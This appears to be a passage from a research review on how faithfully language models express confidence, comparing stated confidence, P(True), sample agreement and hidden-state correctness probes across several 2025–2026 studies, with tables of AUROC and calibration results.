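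That baseline is too lenient. A model that hedged every claim equally, with a decisiveness of 0.5, would convey just as little. But its decisiveness would never differ from its consistency by more than 0.5, and the average gap would be 0.25, for a score of 0.75. Uninformative wording can therefore score anywhere from 0.5 to 0.75, depending on how much the model hedges overall, and a model can raise its score just by sounding less sure of everything.

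The results from 2025 are poor by either standard. The 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 when given no instruction about uncertainty. When Liu and colleagues told them to express uncertainty, using the prompt that worked best for each dataset, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62. In 14 of the 16 models, there was a correlation of less than 0.25 across datasets between how consistent the model's answers were and how decisively it worded them.

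Asking for uncertainty mattered more than the wording of the request, since four differently worded prompts had about the same effect overall. More elaborate strategies raised each tested model's score by up to 0.08. But one method, designed to bring a model's confidence closer to its accuracy by having it recall relevant facts and reflect on them before answering, cut the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on a set of trivia questions from 0.57 to 0.21. Liu and colleagues had a model write the most successful prompts, based on research into metacognition, the human ability to monitor one's own thinking. These prompts raised faithfulness by up to 61%.

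All of this assumes that models use words like "probably" as people do. They might instead have a private code, in which "perhaps", for example, reliably accompanies high consistency. Liu and Cohan tested for this in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They averaged each model's consistency over all the sentences in which it used a given hedge. If the models had a private code, each hedge's average would stay roughly the same across datasets, and different hedges would have clearly different averages.

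Qwen3-32B's sentences with "possibly" in answers to school science questions were more consistent on average than its sentences with "probably" in answers about obscure people and works. In science, sentences with "probably" had an average consistency of 0.96 and those with "possibly" had 0.86. On the questions about obscure people and works, the figures were 0.66 and 0.50. For most models, hedges seemed to fall in a similar order across datasets, but much of that similarity came from the contrast between sentences with and without a hedge. When Liu and Cohan left out the sentences with no hedge, GPT-5's average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.83 to 0.33. In one case, Qwen3-32B wrote that it was "uncertain" that the handball player Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, even though all its further samples agreed with the claim.

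Liu and Cohan also told models that they have excellent self-awareness, using a prompt adapted from the successful ones of 2025. In the four models they tested, the average consistency of different hedges became more similar, so the choice of hedge conveyed less. The earlier gains in faithfulness may therefore have come partly from models hedging more in general, which the score rewards.

### Reasoning before answering

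Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This might help them express confidence faithfully, because any hesitation in the reasoning is part of the text they use to produce the answer. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, scored the steps of such reasoning for faithfulness. The scores were generally between 0.64 and 0.78, but they can't be compared with the 2025 scores because they were averaged differently. Reasoning models tend to stay within a narrow range of confidence, which leaves many of the ten bands empty, so the researchers averaged only over the range that each model used. That makes a high score easier to get. If a model's confidence were spread evenly between 0.7 and 0.9, wording fixed at a decisiveness of 0.8 would score 0.95 without showing which answers the model was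 more confident in.

Training Llama-3.1-8B on reasoning made its wording more doubtful without lowering its measured confidence. On graduate-level science questions, the decisiveness of its wording fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while a measure of its confidence based on token probabilities and hidden states rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89. Faithfulness fell from 0.82 to 0.53. The trained model wrote about nine times as much text, with far more self-questioning and correction. Prompts that had made other models more faithful had almost no effect on reasoning models.

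Yona and colleagues, by contrast, cite two 2025 studies that found reasoning models are significantly better at expressing their confidence, even though they make more factual errors. Both findings could be right, because Gani and colleagues scored the wording of intermediate steps, and a chain of reasoning that repeatedly expresses doubt can still end in a well-judged statement of confidence.

Their results also raise a problem for the idea of faithfulness. They measured confidence from token probabilities, from a combination of token probabilities and hidden states, and from the consistency of repeated samples. Across whole chains of reasoning, decisiveness had a correlation of 0.63 with the token-probability measure and only 0.10 with the consistency measure. A model's wording can match one internal signal and not another, so anyone who claims that a model misreports its confidence has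 to specify which signal they mean.

### Words that models recognise but cannot produce

People with a word on the tip of their tongue can't say it, but they would recognise it at once and can often guess its first letter. In 1966 the psychologists Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone distinguished information that is available in memory from information that is accessible, meaning that a person can retrieve it when needed. This notion of access is less demanding than the internalist's, because it requires only that a person can retrieve the word, not that they can reflect on it.

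Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, looked for a similar state in language models. They collected 2,406 dictionary definitions (1,503 in English and 903 in Chinese) and gave them to six open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families. They left out proper nouns, reworded the definitions so that models could not match them to a memorised dictionary entry, and accepted suitable synonyms as correct.

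Each model attempted each word 21 times, once always choosing the most probable token and 20 times with random draws. The researchers counted a failure only if all 21 attempts missed. The models failed on 15% to 29% of the English words and 57% to 72% of the Chinese ones, which the researchers had chosen to be harder. More attempts might still have produced some of the missed words, since a word that a model produces 10% of the time will be absent from 20 random draws about 12% of the time.

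The next test measured recognition. The model was given the definition and four words to choose from, in four different orders, and passed if it picked the right word at least three times. Among the earlier failures with a clear result on this test, the ratio of recognised to unrecognised words was 11.2 to 1 in English and 4.9 to 1 in Chinese.

This alone does not show that the models had the words stored, because a model could work out which option fits from a good enough definition. When a wrong word that fitted the definition fairly well replaced the right one, models chose it 28% to 41% of the time. When the right word was present, they chose it 48 to 61 percentage points more often. The ratio fell to 3.9 to one in English and 1.7 to one in Chinese when the test used harder wrong options and also required the model to define the word. Under the strictest way of counting, the Chinese models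 recognised fewer words than they failed to recognise.

The main experiment did not use multiple choice. After a model had failed 21 times, the researchers gave it the word's first letter, or the first character in Chinese, and drew 20 new answers. For comparison, they also drew 20 answers with no hint and 20 with a wrong first letter.

| Share of failed words the model then produced | English | Chinese |
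|---|---|---|
| Another try with no hint | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

The largest Qwen model gave an especially clear example when it was given the definition "the belief that a country should conduct its foreign relations without consulting others". It answered "isolationism" 21 times, although it picked "unilateralism" from the four options every time. It produced "unilateralism" in all 20 samples when told that the word began with "u", but never when it was given no letter or a wrong one.

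A first letter is new information, and the model may use it to search for any word that fits both the letter and the definition. The hint would then help the model work out the answer rather than recall one it already knew. Xia and colleagues could not rule this out. They gave models the first letters of invented words, and the models almost never produced those words, but a search through real words would have the same result. They have slightly better evidence against this explanation from pairs of English words that fitted a definition equally well. A hint produced the right word more often than its rival, by 29 percentage points, but this rests on only 44 definitions, and the Chinese words showed no such preference. Ambiguous definitions do not explain the effect, because in 330 failures where most human checkers agreed that only one word would do, the correct letter helped as much as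 it did overall.

So in English, at least, many naming failures occur even though the model has enough information to recognise the word, and to produce it with a little help. Xia and colleagues then tested whether the models' own reports reflected this. Each model could reply with the word, with "TOT" (tip of the tongue) to report that it knew the word but couldn't retrieve it, or with "DK" to report that it didn't know the word. Models were about as likely to answer "TOT" for words they later failed to recognise as for words they recognised. The odds ratio was 1.06, with a margin of error from 0.75 to 1.50, where a ratio of 1 means that the reports carry no information.

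How often a model reported the state depended mostly on its family, but the setting also mattered. In a wider set of 14 models, English reports ranged from 4 for Gemma-3-27B to 1,468 for Mistral-7B, while the number of words each model recognised but couldn't produce ranged from 132 to 521. Llama-3.1-70B made only ten reports when the researchers asked in a fresh conversation. When they asked in the same conversation, just after telling it that its answer was wrong, it reported the state for 78% of the words it could recognise but not produce, though its reports were no more accurate.

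The models' stated confidence did little better. Before trying to name a word, each model rated from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it could pick the word out of four options. This rating predicted whether the model would name the word with an AUROC no better than chance. A version of the question designed to make models use the whole scale reached only 0.50 to 0.59. Signals computed from the models did better, with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.84. P(True) and agreement across samples both outperformed a probe on hidden states, and the failures of the other five models predicted a model's failures better than its own probe did.

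The comparison between stated confidence and P(True) is not quite fair. Each model gave its rating before trying to name the word, while P(True) came afterwards, when there was an answer to examine. The two also measure different things. When a model predicts that it will recognise a word it can't name, it usually does, so its high rating is not a mistake.

Another comparison by Xia and colleagues avoids both problems. They asked the models the same question about recognition in yes-or-no form, also before any attempt, and recorded the probability of the token "Yes". This probability was reliably better than chance at separating the words that models went on to name from the ones they failed to name, and the written rating was not. The two measures had the same timing and subject, but they differed in the form of the question and in whether the researchers used the text the model wrote or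 the probability behind it.

### Is P(True) a report?

These results make it harder to say what a model fails to report. If a model's stated confidence doesn't help predict whether its answers are correct but P(True) does, then a different question elicits information that the stated confidence leaves out. Whether the model failed to report that information depends on whether P(True) counts as a report.

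One reason to count P(True) as something the model says is that it comes from the model's reply to a plain question about its answer. Measuring it doesn't require training a classifier or reading hidden states. A user with no access to probabilities could even estimate it from replies alone, by asking the same question in a hundred fresh chats. At temperature 1, and setting stray replies aside, a model whose P(True) is 0.6 would write "True" in about 60 of them.

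A user who reads a single "True" can't tell how probable that reply was, and nobody reads a hundred replies to find out. An observer can calculate P(True) from the model's behaviour, much as a listener might infer doubt from a slight pause before a yes, even though the speaker hasn't expressed any. But the number doesn't appear in the model's written answer, so it doesn't help a user who relies on that answer.

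Kadavath and colleagues point out that P(True) is about the world, because it depends on whether an answer is correct by generally accepted standards. A model could do well at this just by checking the answer against what it has learned about the topic. P(True) can therefore show that a model has information relevant to its answer and can express it when suitably prompted, but not that the model has consulted its own state.

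A model's output probabilities seem to contain information that its stated confidence leaves out. Claims that a model "knows more than it says" often rest on comparing an internal signal with a single stated number, which is a weak test. A probe that outperforms stated confidence may only have found information that P(True) would also have revealed. To show hidden knowledge in the strict sense, the probe must outperform every score based on the model's output probabilities, and in the word-finding study it did not.

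## Reading correctness from a model's hidden states

A probe reads a model's hidden states, so it can pick up information that doesn't affect the model's output probabilities. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained classifiers to detect false statements from hidden states. Burns and colleagues (2022) found directions in hidden states that separate true statements from false ones, without using labels. Both teams mainly studied text that the model had read but not written. A correctness probe applies the same idea to the model's own answers.

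### Building a correctness probe

The basic method is to save a model's hidden states as it answers questions, mark each answer for correctness, and fit a formula that predicts the marks from the hidden states. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, drew 1,800 questions from each of nine datasets, while Xi and colleagues used 10,000 trivia questions.

Marking the answers with a program that compares text takes little compute, but the program may reject "NYC" when the answer key has "New York City". Many researchers therefore use a second language model as the marker and check some of its marks by hand, as Xi and colleagues did with 700 answers. Marking errors corrupt both the examples used to train the probe and those used to test it.

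Researchers also have to decide which hidden state to give the probe. Correctness is usually easiest to read in the middle layers. Xi and colleagues got their best results about 60% to 65% of the way through the model, while Kale's results were typically best around layers 16 to 24 and often worse near the output. Because the best layer varies, researchers fit a separate probe at each candidate layer and keep the one that does best on a validation set, which is a group of questions set aside for such choices. If they chose the layer using the test questions, luck would inflate the final score.

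Which token's hidden state a probe should read depends on whether the probe is meant to predict correctness before the model answers or evaluate the answer afterwards. Sarfati and colleagues avoid choosing a single token by pooling the hidden states from a whole chain of reasoning.

The logistic formula can easily fit the training answers too closely. A hidden state of 5,120 numbers gives the probe 5,120 weights, and Kale had fewer than 1,000 training answers per dataset. With more weights than answers, a probe can fit every training answer by using coincidental patterns. Xi and colleagues guard against this by penalising large weights, and Kale by first compressing each hidden state to 128 numbers. Keeping the probe simple also helps. When Kale replaced the logistic formula with small neural networks, the calibration error of probes that read completed answers rose from 0.10–0.22 to 0.33–0.48.

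The final test of a probe must use questions that were not in its training set. If three of the model's answers to a question are in the training set and a fourth is in the test set, the probe can classify the fourth correctly just by having learned that the model usually gets that question wrong.

### The tokens that carry the answer

Orgad and colleagues tested probes on four models, the base and assistant versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They used ten datasets, including trivia, maths, film roles, film reviews and common-sense puzzles, and let the models answer in their own words. They define the exact answer tokens, such as "Hartford" in the earlier example, as the tokens that, if changed, would affect whether the answer is correct. In practice, they used a language model to find these tokens.

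When probes were fitted at every position, a strong signal of correctness appeared right after the question, before the model had written anything. The signal weakened as the response went on, peaked at the exact answer tokens, and rose again near the end, though not as high. The early signal can only reflect the question, such as whether the model can generally answer it, while the signal at the peak can also reflect the answer.

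The table gives AUROCs for the two assistants on trivia, maths, and Winobias, a set of sentences in which the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to without relying on gender stereotypes. The figures for token probability and P(True) come from the versions that also use the exact answer tokens.

| | Mistral: trivia | Mistral: pronouns | Mistral: maths | Llama: trivia | Llama: pronouns | Llama: maths |
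|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability (lowest) | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| P(True) | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Probe, last token of response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe, exact answer tokens | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

On trivia, Mistral's probe did worse than token probability when it read the last token and clearly better when it read the answer. A researcher who tried only the last token would have concluded that the hidden states added nothing. The probe's lead also varies greatly, from only 0.04 for Llama on trivia to a very large margin for both models on the pronoun puzzles. The margin on the puzzles is partly due to P(True) doing worse than chance for Mistral, but the probe was also trained on marked answers to similar puzzles, unlike P(True).

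A probe that detected truth in general would also work on tasks it had not been trained on. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the others. Most of the results were better than chance, although the scoring generously counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, on the grounds that a reversed signal is still informative. But the probes rarely did better than token probability, which needs no training. The exceptions were mostly probes trained and tested on tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several signals of correctness, each specific to a skill.

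Later results fit this pattern. Xi and colleagues' trivia probe remained far better calibrated than stated confidence on three other sets of factual questions, but on maths problems its ranking carried over and its calibration did not. Kale's predictors also worked on new datasets of the same kind but gave no consistent benefit when moved between facts, logic and maths. Some researchers doubt that the signals concern correctness at all. Cheang, Chan and colleagues argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2026) that the signals mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) reports that another model's hidden states usually predict a model's errors about as well as the model's own hidden states do.

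### Picking the right answer from many samples

Orgad and colleagues also used their probes to choose between answers, drawing 30 responses to each question and taking the one the probe scored highest. This raised accuracy on all three tasks. They then sorted the trivia questions by the pattern of the 30 responses. The probe made little difference on questions that Mistral mostly got right. It raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points in some other groups, such as questions where the model usually gave the same wrong answer but occasionally the right one, or where a right and a wrong answer were about equally common.

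Those large gains come from questions where the usual methods were bound to do badly. If a model gives the same wrong answer more than half the time, a majority vote will always be wrong. Still, a probe that only recognised hard questions could not have produced the gains, because all 30 responses answer the same question.

From the hidden states of a single answer, Orgad and colleagues' probe could predict whether the model would give many different answers to the question, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90. It was worse at predicting whether the model would consistently give the same wrong answer, with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.67. Repeated sampling can't expose these consistent errors, and they also seem to be harder to identify from hidden states.

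Xi and colleagues had much less success in choosing between answers. Their probe's AUROC within questions was 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral-3-8B, well below its AUROC across questions on most datasets. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest worked about as well as choosing the most common one. The paper cites a similar result from Servedio et al. (2025), who tested earlier claims about truthfulness on more realistic data. The choice of token probably explains part of the disagreement, since Xi and colleagues' probe uses a hidden state from before the answer and Orgad and colleagues' probe uses one from within the answer.

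That may not be the whole explanation. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports nearly the opposite of what Xi and colleagues found. Early in the reasoning, hidden states added little to predicting correctness across questions once each question's difficulty was known, but they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question.

### A definition of hidden knowledge

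Showing that a model knows more than it expresses requires a measure of knowledge that applies to both its hidden states and its output. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) proposed one in *Inside-Out*. They argue that sorting single statements into true and false is weak evidence of knowledge, because a model may detect that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one. Their measure instead compares right and wrong answers to the same question.

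Take a question q and form every possible pair of a correct answer a and a plausible wrong answer b. Let S be any method of scoring answers that uses the model. The model's knowledge of the fact, relative to S, is the share of pairs that S puts in the right order:

K(S) = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, b)) / (total number of pairs)

If a question has several phrasings, K is the average over all of them. A second measure, K*, is 1 if every pair is in the right order for every phrasing, and 0 otherwise. K is much like AUROC within a single question, except that a tie counts as a failure rather than half a success.

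In an invented example, the question is which city is the capital of Australia. There are five candidates, two of which are correct because they are different ways of writing the same answer:

| Candidate | Correct? | Output probability | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | No | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Canberra | Yes | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| The city of Canberra | Yes | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Melbourne | No | 0.05 | 0.10 |
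| Perth | No | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the three wrong ones gives six pairs. Output probability ranks each correct answer above Melbourne and Perth but below Sydney, so four pairs are in the right order and K is 4/6, or 0.67. The probe ranks both correct answers above all three wrong ones, so its K and K* are both 1. The model will usually answer "Sydney", although its hidden states contain enough information to rank Canberra first.

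Gekhman and colleagues divide scores into two classes. External scores may use only the model's token probabilities, including those behind P(True). Internal scores may also use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score T satisfies:

average K(T) > max over external S of [average K(S)] + Δ

The averages are over the facts, and Δ is a margin that excludes differences small enough to be due to chance. The Canberra example would therefore count towards hidden knowledge only if every external score were clearly below the probe's K of 1. If P(True) also ordered all six pairs correctly, the example would show no hidden knowledge.

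### Results from 1,000 answers per question

Gekhman and colleagues applied the definition to the assistant versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They used about 1,700 test questions about a person's spouse, a book's author, a product's manufacturer or an artist's record label. They chose these subjects because the answers are hard to guess and easy to mark.

For each question, the researchers collected 1,000 random samples and the answer the model gave when it chose the most probable token at each step. A language model graded the answers. In 64% of cases, the dataset's answer was not among the samples, so the researchers added it. They compared the probe with three external scores, which were the probability of the whole answer, the same probability corrected for length, and P(True). They also tried asking the models for a confidence number, but left this method out because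 it worked poorly.

They trained the probe mainly on questions that the model could answer. For each question, they paired the model's correct answer with a wrong one sampled at a high temperature. They wanted the probe to learn to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones when the model probably had the relevant knowledge.

The probe had a higher average K than every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. P(True) was always the best external score, and the probe's K was on average 40% higher (as 0.70 is 40% higher than 0.50). The lead was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. Llama's smaller lead is mostly due to P(True), because the other two external scores were much further behind the probe.

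One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 samples. The two correct and four wrong candidates form eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The answer's probability ranked three pairs correctly, P(True) ranked five correctly, with a tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group", and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

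Yet the probe's scores for this question were low. It gave "Volvo Buses" 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.080, just above the 0.065 it gave "BMW Group". If the scores are read as probabilities, every candidate was more likely wrong than right. K measures only the order of the scores, so a model can count as knowing a fact perfectly even when the probe scores the right answer only slightly above a wrong one.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in any sample. That figure fell to 7.2% when the count also required the model to give the correct answer a probability below 1%.

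Some of these first places may be luck. Random scores would rank all eight Volvo pairs correctly about once in 15 attempts, and a lucky first place is more likely when there are fewer wrong candidates. But the probe's training should have lowered its scores for answers the model never gives. Its correct examples were the model's most probable answers and its wrong ones came from high-temperature sampling, so a probe that had only learned to favour probable text would have ranked the added answer near the bottom.

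The study's comparison with output probabilities is less conclusive. The definition requires the probe to beat every possible external score, but Gekhman and colleagues tested only three. The probe was also trained on marked examples of the same four kinds of question, while the external scores were not trained at all. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) improves when the prompt includes worked examples or other samples from the model, so a better external score might close part of the gap.

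The practical benefit was also modest. Averaged over the three models, the most probable answer was right 21.2% of the time, the most common sample 22.0%, and the sample with the highest probe score 23.7%. Choosing a correct sample whenever there was one would have given 44.3%, so the probe missed the right answer on nearly half of the questions where it was available. Adding the correct answer to the candidates raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%. These figures are more consistent with Xi and colleagues' weak results within questions than with the largest gains that Orgad and colleagues report.

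### Probes and stated confidence on the same questions

In 2026, several researchers compared probes directly with models' stated confidence, which neither Orgad and colleagues nor Gekhman and colleagues had done. Kale asked five open models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, to state their chance of success before answering and again afterwards. Each time, Kale also trained probes on the hidden state the model reached after reading the request for a confidence number. The table shows the difference between the best probe and stated confidence on the same test questions.

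| Subject | AUROC, before | AUROC, after | Calibration error, before | Calibration error, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | +0.11 | +0.10 | −0.18 | −0.17 |
| Logic | +0.09 | +0.15 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| Maths | +0.05 | +0.07 | −0.01 | −0.06 |

The gains in calibration are weak evidence that the hidden states held information missing from the model's stated confidence. Kale selected questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of the total. The probe learned this mix from its training answers, but the model had no access to it. Learning the mix does not improve AUROC, so the smaller gains in AUROC are better evidence.

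Kale also looked at how much of this information is present before the model answers. On factual questions, a probe that read the hidden state before the answer had an average AUROC of 0.696, and one that read it afterwards had 0.756. Kale then trained a new predictor on the earlier hidden states to predict the later probe's scores instead of right-or-wrong labels. It reached 0.731, closing more than half of the gap. A graded score contains more information about each example than a right-or-wrong label, so the predictor could extract information from the early states that training on labels had missed.

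Xi and colleagues compared their trivia probe with stated confidence on two reasoning models and four datasets. The probe did better on all three measures in every case, and its calibration error was 5 to 38 times lower. The ratio was largest for Qwen3-14B on simple questions about named people and things. The model answered 27% of these correctly, and calibration error was 0.529 for stated confidence and 0.014 for the probe. Its stated confidence was far too high but still ranked its answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.812 against 0.913 for the probe.

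In one case, stated confidence ranked answers as well as the probe did. Sarfati and colleagues studied an eight-billion-parameter model trained to forecast events from news articles. The model's stated probability had an AUROC of 0.758 and the probe had one of 0.756, although the probe's calibration error was about half as large. When the model stated a probability of 0.93, it was right 70% of the time. The two signals also tended to move together. When the researchers removed an article from the prompt or inserted a misleading one, the probe's score correctly predicted in 84% of cases whether the stated probability rose or fell.

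That model had been trained for forecasting. On GLM-4.5-Air, which the researchers had not trained this way, the probe had an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.691 for stated confidence. On a related model, GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe's lead was similar at first but was no longer clear after the researchers removed responses whose reasoning gave away the answer. The two signals may differ more in other models. Tran reports that Miao and Ungar found the direction a probe uses to predict accuracy to be nearly perpendicular to the one behind stated confidence.

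Sarfati and colleagues also compared a probe with output probabilities on competition maths problems harder than those in its training set. On an ordinary Qwen3-8B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.752 for the best other signal, which was based on the probability of the whole response. After training designed to improve the model's stated confidence, the probe's lead narrowed, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best other signal. A rescaled version of stated confidence was then slightly better calibrated than the probe.

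Ghosh and colleagues added agreement across samples to the comparison. They had 842 questions for which they could measure all three signals, from a study of five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. To separate calibration from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, they used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It splits into three parts:

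Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is a form of calibration error, and resolution measures how far accuracy varies between answers with high and low confidence. Uncertainty depends only on the share of correct answers, which was 28% here. Assigning 28% confidence to every answer would give a reliability error of zero, no resolution and a Brier score of about 0.20.

| Signal | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
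|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, rescaled | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement across ten samples | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence has the lowest calibration error but the worst Brier score, because it stays close to the average and so does little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Agreement among the model's samples has twice the resolution. The probe falls between the two, but Ghosh and colleagues trained it to predict, from the hidden state at the end of the question, whether the samples would disagree, not whether the answer was correct. It was in effect a way to forecast agreement with little compute. On most sets of factual questions, a classifier given only the question's words did about as well as the probe did at the earliest layer where its forecast was usable.

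They also found that stated confidence depends heavily on how one asks for it. They asked for a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels such as "fairly confident", and a choice between answering and passing under a penalty for errors. The pairwise correlations between the three measures were 0.13, 0.25 and −0.07. About 87% of the numbers were 90 or higher, and in about a quarter of those cases the same model chose to pass. Any measured gap between a probe and stated confidence is therefore specific to how the model was asked.

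### From detecting errors to correcting them

A probe that predicts errors does not automatically help the model avoid them. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) had Qwen3 models stop partway through maths problems and write questions about their own solutions. A probe on the hidden states before and after each question predicted how often the finished solution would be right. If the predicted rate was low, a second model answered one of the questions, and the first model used the answer to rewrite its current step.

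These interventions were as likely to break a correct solution as to fix an incorrect one. Luo and colleagues conclude that the model does not necessarily use the signal to assess its own work. Another possible explanation is that the helper, usually the same model with the same information, could not do better, whether or not the first model's processing reflected the mistake.

### How far the results reach

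Apart from the two GLM models, every model these researchers probed has 32 billion weights or fewer. Gekhman and colleagues used models with 7 to 9 billion weights because they had to generate, mark and score so many answers to each question. Their results also show that generalising from a few models is risky, since Gemma and Llama are about the same size but the gap was four times as large in one as in the other.

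Results from a different task suggest that hidden knowledge in the strict sense may shrink as models grow. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3 models whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, answered "yes" all 1,200 times. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.89 for the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no". In the eight-billion-weight model, the probe's AUROC was higher by less than 0.01. This pattern may not hold for factual questions, because the model has to recall the answer, whereas a logic problem supplies all the information it needs.

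Kale also tested two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but could measure only their stated confidence. The confidence they stated after answering had an AUROC of 0.75 and 0.79 respectively on maths, higher than the 0.67 that Kale's probes averaged on the open models. On factual questions it was 0.61 and 0.70, so an internal signal could still do much better.

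## What a probe may be detecting instead of correctness

A correctness probe learns to separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones, and anything that usually accompanies right answers can help it do so. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives an example. Suppose a dataset combines easy questions about events the model read about in training with questions about later events. Nearly all the right answers will be about the earlier events, so a probe can score well by detecting mentions of 2025. Testing it on new questions from the same dataset would not expose the problem, because they have the same pattern. Adding obscure questions about earlier events would, because the model gets many of those wrong too.

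Researchers usually test such explanations by checking whether the probe does better than a second predictor that has the suspected clue but no access to the model's hidden states.

### What the labels teach the probe

A probe learns from labelled answers that the model may never have had, so some of its success may come from that training rather than from anything the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure this for grammar. They trained probes on the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They then built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't represent these labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which label.

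The difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task is its selectivity:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on grammar, but the neural network can learn almost any labelling of the words, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. ELMo's layers also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They may be more accurate on the first layer simply because it makes individual words easier to tell apart.

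*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts that probes need a baseline but objects to using the control task as one. In English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. A probe does best on the control task by memorising each word's label and guessing the most common label for new words, so the task may be too unlike a real language task for a fair comparison.

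Words recur between training and test, but a good test of a correctness probe uses only new questions, so a probe trained on shuffled marks has nothing useful to memorise. When Xia and colleagues shuffled the marks in their word-finding study, the probe's AUROC fell to about 0.51. This check can catch mistakes such as test questions leaking into the training set. It does not show what the probe learned from the real marks, because shuffling destroys every pattern in them, including those unrelated to the model's knowledge. A probe that only detected rare words would pass the check. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that hidden states encode the property being probed, but that inference is too strong for correctness probes.

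A control is more informative if it leaves the suspected shortcut available to the probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed when copied into another run of the model. States from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. For the controls, the researchers shuffled the success labels only among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. On average, the real probes' AUROC was about 0.28 higher than the control probes' for a Llama model and 0.26 higher for a Qwen model, so the real probes detected more than position.

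Even when a probe detects something real, the choice of labels affects what it detects. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied Qwen3 models on hard maths problems. They restarted each failed attempt from many points to see whether the model could still reach the right answer. Some attempts were near misses, where the model could still have solved the problem from any point tested, while others were lost at one particular step. On the eight-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on whether final answers were right scored the lost attempts higher than the near misses in 76% of comparisons. A probe trained mainly on how often the restarts succeeded did so in 40%.

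Both probes used hidden states from the same layers. They differed in more than their labels, so the labels may not fully explain why their orderings differed. But a researcher who had trained only one of them could easily have mistaken its ordering for the model's own assessment of how close each attempt came.

People who believe models have hidden knowledge can accept all of this. If a simple probe works on new questions, the hidden states must contain information that helps predict correctness, since the training labels alone contain no information about those questions. The remaining disagreement is about what the information in the hidden states is.

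### Clues in the visible text

A model computes its hidden states from text, so much of the information in them is also available from the text itself. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* recommends comparing every probe with a classifier that uses only simple features of the question, such as its length, subject and keywords. According to the paper, research on probes omits this control more often than any other.

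Subhnil and colleagues made a similar comparison with the model's written reasoning. Their text classifier used eleven features, including how often the model checked its work or went back over a step. Its AUROC was 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one, compared with the probe's 0.81 for both. They had decided in advance to count the probe as using information in the hidden states only if it led by at least 0.05, and its lead was smaller than that. The lead was still clearly above zero, and adding the probe's score to the eleven features improved the predictions. So the hidden states contained some information that the features missed, but less than the probe's AUROC alone would suggest.

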